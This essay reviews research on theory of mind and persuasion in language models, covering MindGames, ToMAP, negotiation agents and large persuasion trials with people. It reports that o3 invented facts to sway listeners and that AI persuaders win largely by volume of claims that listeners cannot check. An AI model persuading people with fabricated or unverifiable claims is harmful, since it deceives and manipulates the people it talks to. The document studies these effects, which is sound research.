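The menu result shows that o1-preview could gather the information and use it when the format made its options explicit. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has an accurate model of the listener. This is a fair point about Dana, who would need some idea of what could be keeping Leo at home. It is less convincing when the listener is a bot whose rules the menu explains, because the model may simply have learned how the game works.

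Apparently, o1-preview did no better when the listener was screening software. This suggests a general difficulty with finding out what it needs to know before acting, rather than one specific to reasoning about minds. However, the software effectively has hidden preferences too, and 20 games could easily miss a moderate improvement.

People could also learn by playing up to five games, and some began to win after the first. But o3 had no memory of its earlier games. Since a single example raised o1-preview's success to 60%, this difference could explain a good part of the gap between o3 and people. A fairer comparison would use only each person's first game, or let the model remember its earlier games.

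GPT-4o's labeling mistakes may have kept some persuaders from winning. The researchers checked its labels for 74 messages from the three experiments and found that it had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact. When GPT-4o misses a disclosure, the bot doesn't register the fact. This affects people as well as o3, and a persuader can notice the problem because the bot repeats what it has registered. But long, flowing arguments may be harder to classify than sentences like "Proposal C will decrease safety", which would put persuaders who rely on them at a disadvantage.

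### What persuaded the human listeners?

The bot keeps its current choice when another option ties with it, which explains some of the difference between the experiments. In the AI-policy example, A and C tie once the listener knows that A speeds up development, and the bot stays with C. A person who knows that the other player wants A might well choose it, since it is just as good for them as C. In 20% of the games in the second experiment, listeners chose a different option from the bot's that was equally good given the facts they had heard.

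The 7.5% chance level therefore doesn't apply to people. Suppose the listener in the example settles every tie in the persuader's favour. A persuader who disclosed two facts at random would then win 35% of games, and one who disclosed four would win 45%. In the second experiment, with the mind hidden, human persuaders disclosed 1.9 facts per game and won 34%, while o3 disclosed 4.4 and won 51%. Real persuaders don't pick facts at random, and real listeners won't settle every tie this way. Still, a listener who tends to favour the persuader in ties could account for most of these wins without any clever rhetoric.

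Agreeing could still leave listeners better off. In another 19% of games, they made a choice that was better for them than the bot's, judged on all nine facts. In the example, a listener with complete information would give A one point and C none, so a persuader who wins the listener over to A has helped them, even while hiding that B is better still.

The bot's verdicts on these conversations are also poor evidence about what the persuaders could do. People won 29% of their games against the bot, but the bot would have accepted their proposal in only 2% of the comparable conversations with human listeners. A persuader whose listener has already agreed has no reason to keep looking for the winning facts, so the 2% for o3 can't show that it was unable to find them.

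Another possible reason for o3's success, unrelated to theory of mind, is that it made things up. In a game about school lunches, a listener preferred Proposal A because it improved both animal welfare and student choice. o3 replied that the extra options would lead to 15–20% food waste and wipe out the savings, and the listener switched to Proposal B. In a game about ocean energy, o3 promised that 2% of the revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The persuader's instructions specify only whether each attribute will increase, decrease or stay the same, so o3 must have invented these details.

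But o3 did sometimes use what its listeners told it. When someone in another ocean-energy game said, without being asked, that "the health of the oceans is the most important thing", o3 immediately built its case for Proposal B around reefs, kelp and acidification. o3 also used such information well in the revealed condition of the first experiment, so Moore and colleagues may be underestimating how much the listeners' hints helped.

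Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 may win by flooding the conversation with information, but their results give this little support. The number of facts disclosed had no significant effect on success in either experiment after they controlled for message length and who the persuader was. Longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment. However, these effects are hard to separate because o3's messages were usually well over twice as long as people's.

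### How solid are the results with people?

The researchers excluded more than half of the games in the second and third experiments. In the second, they dropped 47 of the 413 games because nobody finished them, and another 182 because the listener's first choice, made before any messages arrived, wasn't the best one according to the assigned preferences. In the third, they dropped 52 of the 422 games because they were unfinished and 224 because the first choice was wrong.

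The rule makes sense because a listener who misunderstands the game can't show whether a persuader has understood them. But it doesn't remove everyone who was confused. Half of the finished games in the second experiment began with a wrong choice. If all these mistakes were guesses among the three proposals, about half of the remaining games would also have come from people who guessed, but correctly.

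The third experiment has a more serious problem, because the survey seems to have been a poor guide to what o3's listeners wanted in the game. Of the 166 finished games with o3 as the persuader, 125 (75%) began with a choice that didn't fit the listener's survey answers. Random choices would fail to fit 67% of the time, and the figure for human persuaders was 49%. The researchers assigned listeners at random, and listeners made this choice before the conversation, so the difference presumably comes from who happened to be in each group. If the survey was a poor guide, the revealed condition often gave o3 wrong information about its listeners' values.

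After these exclusions, o3 won 17 of 18 games (94%) when the listener's mind was revealed. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the same listener could appear in several games.

Some conclusions also depend on which games count. Moore and colleagues repeated their analysis with all the finished games:

| Third experiment | Only games with the expected first choice | All finished games |
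|---|---|---|
| o3 does better with the mind revealed than hidden | Significant | Not significant |
| Revealing the mind helps o3 more than people | Significant, but not after correction for multiple tests | Not significant |
| o3 beats people with the mind revealed | Significant, but narrowly not after correction | Significant |
| o3 beats people with the mind hidden | Not significant | Significant |

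The broader analysis isn't necessarily better, because some listeners may have chosen the persuader's proposal before the conversation. Under both rules, o3 did far better than the 7.5% chance level, but that baseline is too low for human listeners. The safest conclusion is that o3 persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did, and probably more often when it could see its listeners' preferences.

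Giving o3 false information about its listener's mind could show that it persuades without modelling the listener. If it won just as often, it would not be relying on that information. Moore and colleagues suggest comparing how the same people do in the first and third experiments. If those who beat the bot were also better at changing real opinions, planning theory of mind would matter for ordinary persuasion after all.

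### Changing beliefs without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5, on a different kind of planning, in which the model has to bring about certain beliefs by moving people and objects, as if it were staging the Sally-Anne test instead of watching it. For example, the goal may be for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room, when it is really at reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

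The test has 600 tasks, which are versions of 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals involve second-order beliefs. Forty people tried 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag display. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a spectator test, with a story and questions about the resulting beliefs.

The table shows the percentage of correct results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

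| | Bringing the beliefs about | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| People | 55 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 7 |

Among the four strongest models, the ranking on the spectator test was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking on bringing the beliefs about. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at answering questions and worst at bringing the beliefs about, while GPT-5 was worst at the first and best at the second. GPT-5 also succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that companies' training of models to act may have made tasks in this form easier for them.

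GPT-5's lead over people calls for some caution. The human participants had first passed two simple practice tasks, but they were ordinary online recruits, had one attempt at each task, and used a different interface from the models. GPT-5's performance also varied more across settings than people's did, which may mean it relies more on familiar associations. On tasks with only true beliefs, people and GPT-5 each scored just under 90%.

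The result weakens the claim that language models in general can't plan several steps ahead to change a belief. But the characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them, and the task specifies which beliefs the model has to produce. Slater and colleagues don't test whether it can work out desires or intentions. In MindGames, o3 struggled with an earlier step, finding out what the listener knew and wanted, whereas GPT-5 could do well on the new test without asking any questions.

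## Do persuaders who model their listener persuade more?

Moore and colleagues designed MindGames so that the winning facts differ from listener to listener, and o3 won far more games against the bot when it could see what the bot knew and liked. Ordinary persuasion may not work like that. Dana might get Leo to the hut without ever learning about his Sunday deadline, just by mentioning enough attractions. Researchers have three ways to find out whether modelling a listener helps:

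- Correlation: they test whether people or models with better theory of mind also persuade better. If they do, one ability may be helping the other, or something else, such as age, may be improving both.
- An added component: they give a persuader a part that estimates the listener's state of mind, and compare it with the same persuader without that part. The comparison is only fair if nothing else changes.
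- Supplied knowledge: they tell some persuaders about their listener and leave others to talk to a stranger. This can show what the information is worth, but not whether a persuader could have found it out.

### Theory of mind and persuasion in children

In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Peterson and colleagues gave theory-of-mind tests to 167 children aged 3 to 12, who also took part in unscripted persuasive conversations. Some of the children were deaf or autistic. In every group, older children made more high-level, informative arguments. Peterson and colleagues describe theory of mind and persuasion skills as interconnected.

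Age makes such a link hard to interpret. A ten-year-old usually understands other minds better than a four-year-old, but also knows more words and has had more practice at getting their way. Some of the children had delayed theory of mind, which helps because researchers can compare them with others of the same age. But having had fewer long conversations could by itself put a child behind in both theory of mind and persuasion. Arguing with people may also teach children about minds, even when they fail to persuade anyone.

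A search for a comparable study of language models found none, though one may exist. Such a study would have to test models on persuasion or negotiation dialogues and also measure how well the same models persuade or bargain. ToMELP comes close, but it used a language model to rate the messages and had no listener.

Part of the data needed to answer this question already exists. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 people in the UK. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Yu and colleagues tested on PersuasiveToM, moved opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. The March 2025 version, thought to be about the same size, moved them by 11.8 points. Testing the newer version on PersuasiveToM would show whether it is also better at inferring persuadees' mental states.

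A correlation between theory-of-mind and persuasion scores across many models would need more careful interpretation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model went with 1.6 more points of persuasion. If larger models also do better on theory-of-mind tests, the two scores will rise together even if neither ability helps the other.

### A persuader that predicts objections

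Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, added two components to a small persuader with 3 billion parameters. It works like this:

1. The persuader writes three counterclaims that the listener might believe. For Leo, these could be that a weekend at home is more restful, that the trip will run late on Sunday and that the hut will be crowded.
2. A separate small network reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each counterclaim, on a five-point scale.
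3. The persuader gets the counterclaims and the estimates in its prompt, reasons in writing and then writes its next message.

The listener is another language model, and its prompt makes it start out opposed to the claim. After each of its replies, Han and colleagues ask it to rate both the claim and the opposite claim from 0 to 4, because language models sometimes agree with both. They combine the ratings into one agreement score:

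$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s_{\text{claim}} - s_{\text{opposite}}}{8}$$

A listener that rates the claim 3 and its opposite 1 has a score of 0.75.

They then train the persuader by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many messages and learns to write more of those that earn a high reward. If a message raises the score, the reward is the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that it covers:

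$$r = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}}$$

Raising the score from 0.25 to 0.50 earns a reward of 0.33, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 earns the full reward of 1. Han and colleagues chose this formula because they think a listener who already mostly agrees is harder to persuade further.

The table shows how many percentage points of agreement the persuader gained after each side had spoken three times, averaged over three sets of debate topics. Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B as the listener during training and used the other two listeners only for testing. All these models have since been superseded.

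| | Listener: Qwen2.5 7B | Listener: Llama 3.1 8B | Listener: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 3B as persuader** | | | |
| No extra training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B as persuader** | | | |
| No extra training | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

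For the Llama persuader, ordinary reinforcement learning brought most of the improvement, and the two components added between one and five points. For the Qwen persuader, the components helped against the listener used in training but slightly hurt results against Llama 3.1. Against Phi-4, reinforcement learning alone made the Qwen persuader worse, so ToMAP scored almost six points higher than that version but only half a point higher than the model with no extra training.

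Han and colleagues report that ToMAP has a 26% advantage over reinforcement learning alone, but the averages in their results give 20% for the Qwen persuader and 12% for the Llama one. They also note that ToMAP beats much larger models such as GPT-4o, which gained 12.5 points on average. GPT-4o was not trained on this task, however, so that comparison is weak evidence that modelling a listener helps.

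### Better tracking or more training?

To find out where the gain comes from, Han and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. These are the results for the Qwen persuader against the listener it had trained with:

| | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|
| No extra training, no predictions | 8.4 |
| No extra training, with predictions in the prompt | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 |
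| ToMAP, trained with counterclaims but no attitude estimates | 11.9 |
| ToMAP, with the predictions removed after training | 14.5 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 |
| ToMAP, with the listener's true attitudes | 19.4 |

An untrained persuader made no use of the predictions about its listener. GPT-4o improved slightly with them, from 10.2 to 11.7, but it reached 12.1 when the prompt just encouraged it to think for longer. Apparently a model has to learn how to use such predictions.

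The best evidence that the predictions matter comes from removing them. Without them, the trained ToMAP persuader did about as well as one trained only with reinforcement learning, and with them it gained almost five points more. The extra training can't explain this difference, because the trained model is the same in both cases. Some of the drop may occur because the model hadn't seen prompts without predictions in training, but it would be a coincidence if that lowered its performance almost exactly to the level of reinforcement learning alone.

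The persuader that had counterclaims but no attitude estimates did worse than the one with no listener model. A list of possible objections may distract a persuader that has no estimate of which ones the listener holds.

True attitudes were hardly better than estimated ones. Han and colleagues conclude that their estimates are reliable, but a rough idea of the listener may also be enough. Training a persuader with shuffled attitudes would help settle this. If it did as well as ToMAP, the content of the estimates wouldn't matter.

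The gain could also come from more varied messages or longer reasoning. The persuader trained only with reinforcement learning increasingly repeated itself, with up to 12% of the eight-word sequences in its messages overlapping with the previous message. Both versions with counterclaims avoided this. But variety can't fully explain the gain, since the version without attitude estimates was also varied and still did poorly. ToMAP's written reasoning also grew longer during training, so it used more computation per message, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this extra computation from that of better use of the estimates.

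Every listener ToMAP had to persuade was a language model. Human experts read 100 of the conversations, and their judgments of the listener's final attitude matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the listener's replies fit its ratings, but a person might have reacted differently to the same arguments. When GPT-3.5 played the persuadee in Zhang and Zhou's evaluation, it was persuaded far more often than the real persuadees in PersuasionForGood donated. Han and colleagues reply that persuading language models has its own practical uses, since companies now use them in customer service.

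### Negotiators that estimate the other side

The idea of giving a negotiator a model of its opponent is older than today's chatbots. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, built an agent that haggles over second-hand goods. It guesses from the conversation what type of person it is dealing with, such as a cooperative or an aggressive one. It then predicts how this opponent would reply to each move it could make, and favours the moves that lead to a good position. It multiplies these preferences by those it has learned from ordinary reinforcement learning:

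$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \cdot \pi_{\text{ToM}}(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of making move $a$. Suppose the ordinary policy assigns 60% to insisting on $250 and 40% to offering $230. The agent then recognises that the buyer tends to walk away, and its opponent model assigns 20% to insisting on $250 and 80% to offering $230. Multiplying the two probabilities for each move gives 0.12 for $250 and 0.32 for $230, so the agent offers $230 with probability 0.32/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 73%.

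The agent reached about 20% more agreements than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when both faced a mixture of apparently simulated opponents. But the ordinary agent doesn't look ahead, so the gain could come from predicting replies rather than from identifying the opponent's personality. Yang and colleagues also built a version that predicts replies without explicitly guessing personality, and comparing the two versions is a better test of what that guess adds.

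*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* presents a newer agent, BOND, for the campsite game. There are six possible orders of priority for food, water and firewood. BOND gives each a probability and uses a language model to score how well the conversation fits each order. It then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$p_t(\theta) = \frac{L_t(\theta)\, p_{t-1}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L_t(\theta')\, p_{t-1}(\theta')}$$

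$\theta$ is an order of priority and $L_t(\theta)$ is its score. Suppose all six orders start out equally likely, and the two with food on top score twice as high as the rest. Each of those two then rises to 25%, and each of the other four falls to 12.5%. BOND then searches for the split of the packages with the highest sum of its own points and the partner's expected points.

BOND's designers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate this system and write down its six probabilities before it acts. They scored the probabilities by their average squared error, where 0 is perfect and giving all six options equal probability scores 0.139. The original system scored 0.085 and its imitator 0.114. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities. But its probabilities were the shares of only five sampled answers, so five matching answers counted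 as certainty and added a large error when they were wrong.

The larger model nevertheless did better than the imitator at matching people's decisions to accept or reject an offer. The imitator's actions also had little to do with its beliefs. The table covers 181 turns on which it made a decision or had an offer to consider, and compares its action with the one that BOND's planner would recommend given the imitator's own probabilities:

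| | Action matches the recommendation | Action doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely order is correct | 49 | 67 |
| Most likely order is wrong | 27 | 38 |

The imitator followed its own beliefs about 42% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, so correcting them would often not change its actions. But not every mismatch is a mistake, because the recommendation weighs the partner's points equally with the agent's own, and a negotiator may have good reason to want more for itself.

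These tests measured how well BOND estimates priorities in recorded CaSiNo dialogues. No partner responded to its offers, so the tests can't show whether it would get a better deal.

The agent in *ASTRA* (2025) asks about its partner's preferences early in the negotiation, then checks whether its conclusions fit the partner's behaviour. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to add evidence from the conversation to a Bayesian estimate of each opponent's preferences. ASTRA's agent is closer to planning theory of mind because it seeks information that its partner hasn't offered.

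### A predictor tested on people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a method for choosing persuasive replies on human listeners, although they don't describe it as theory of mind. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a listener would change their mind. At each turn, a persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor selected the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most.

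This raised the persuasiveness of two Llama models by 2.3 points on average. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of a conversation rose from about 6 to about 9 points. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively, perhaps because each model's replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter.

Extra computation can't easily explain the improvement, since picking one of 12 replies at random would be no better than writing a single reply. The predictor must have picked out replies that worked on people. But it may have done so without modelling what a particular person believed. The Llama models made about one more factual claim per conversation when the predictor chose their replies, so the predictor may partly have learned that listeners respond to facts. In Moore and colleagues' terms, this would be associative theory of mind.

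### Telling a persuader about its listener

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was also instructed to use this information to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

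The table compares each type of opponent with a person who had no information about the participant. It shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| A person with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |

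An 81% increase in the odds means that when a GPT-4 debate and a human debate differ in persuasiveness, GPT-4's is more persuasive 64% of the time. The information didn't measurably help human debaters.

The difference between the first two rows shows whether personal information helped GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, but in *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, they attributed that result to a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were 49% higher with the information than without it, but the confidence interval runs from −3% to +128% and the P value is 0.07. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat people without it, but not how much the information contributed.

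Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and found a small but reliable benefit. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with such explanations and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party.
- They gave all this information to the predictor that chose among possible replies.

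Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and never more than 1 point. An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounts for about a twentieth of that. Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
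| Choosing among replies with the predictor, for the Llama models | 2.3 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |

### Why do the two trials disagree?

Since the correction, the study by Salvi and colleagues and the larger trial disagree much less. Only 150 people in the Salvi study debated each version of GPT-4, and the resulting interval includes both no benefit and a very large one. The larger trial's effect of 0.43 points out of 100 is less than 0.02 on a five-point scale, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated the difference between personalised GPT-4 and a human opponent at 0.36 on that scale, give or take 0.24.

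There could still be a real difference, because the two trials gave models different opportunities to learn about their listener. Participants in the debates argued for an assigned side, so their messages gave GPT-4 little information about their real opinions. In the political conversations, people spoke for themselves over seven turns on average, so a model without personal information could pick up much of what the personalised one was given at the start. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having some information in advance, which may be much smaller than the benefit of paying attention to the listener.

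Knowing the listener may also help more when messages are short. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 write only one or two sentences in each of three stages, so it could make only a few arguments. Suppose half of all listeners would move 12 points after an argument about cost and 8 after one about fairness, and the other half would do the reverse. A persuader with room for one argument would move listeners 10 points on average if it didn't know which argument each preferred, and 12 if it did. With room for both arguments, it would move them 12 points whether or not it knew, assuming each listener responds to the better one.

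These results also show that information about a listener helps only if listeners differ in what persuades them. If everyone found the argument about cost more convincing, knowing the listener wouldn't help. MindGames builds in such differences, which may be why being shown the listener's mental state helped o3 so much there. Researchers disagree about how large these differences are in politics.

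*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, also reports mixed results from other trials. Matching a model's rhetoric to a listener's party brought no consistent benefit, while adverts matched to personality had small but measurable effects. The survey suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best and by how much, since a persuader can always ignore extra information. In practice, a model may use that information even when it doesn't help. Gender and employment status, for example, reveal little about why someone opposes school uniforms, so a persuader that relies on them may guess wrong.

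### The source of AI's lead over expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Its four studies, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The first three studies were about UK policy, and the table shows how many more points the models moved opinions than each group of people did.

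| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the fourth study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the charity from PersuasionForGood. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21p on average, and one with a professional canvasser by 7p. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. The effects on opinions also faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

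To find the source of the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

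When message length was limited, the AI lost its lead and tied with the debaters. The limit didn't change the AI's ability to understand its listener, although shorter messages left less room to use it. If the AI had been winning because it understood people better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead. Understanding the listener may still matter, since the AI and the debaters may both need it to persuade as well as they did under the limit.

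Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The 89% figure comes from a correlation between group averages, so it can't show that the number of claims alone caused the differences. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

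Paying attention to the listener showed no comparable benefit. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. That comparison wasn't randomised, but one in the 2025 experiments was. Their prompts included moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens and exchanges experiences. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, though the models may have carried out these strategies badly.

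People did feel less understood by the slowed-down AI, by about 7 points out of 100, even though its ability to read them was the same. In the donation study, participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. A long, detailed reply can apparently make people feel understood too, so listeners' impressions are a poor guide to how well a persuader has modelled them.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to hit on one that matters to the listener. In the last case, quantity would substitute for theory of mind. An AI that lists 37 facts about the mountain hut will probably mention the early bus, even without knowing that Leo is worried about Sunday. To test this, researchers could hold the number of claims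 constant and vary how many of them address what the listener has said.
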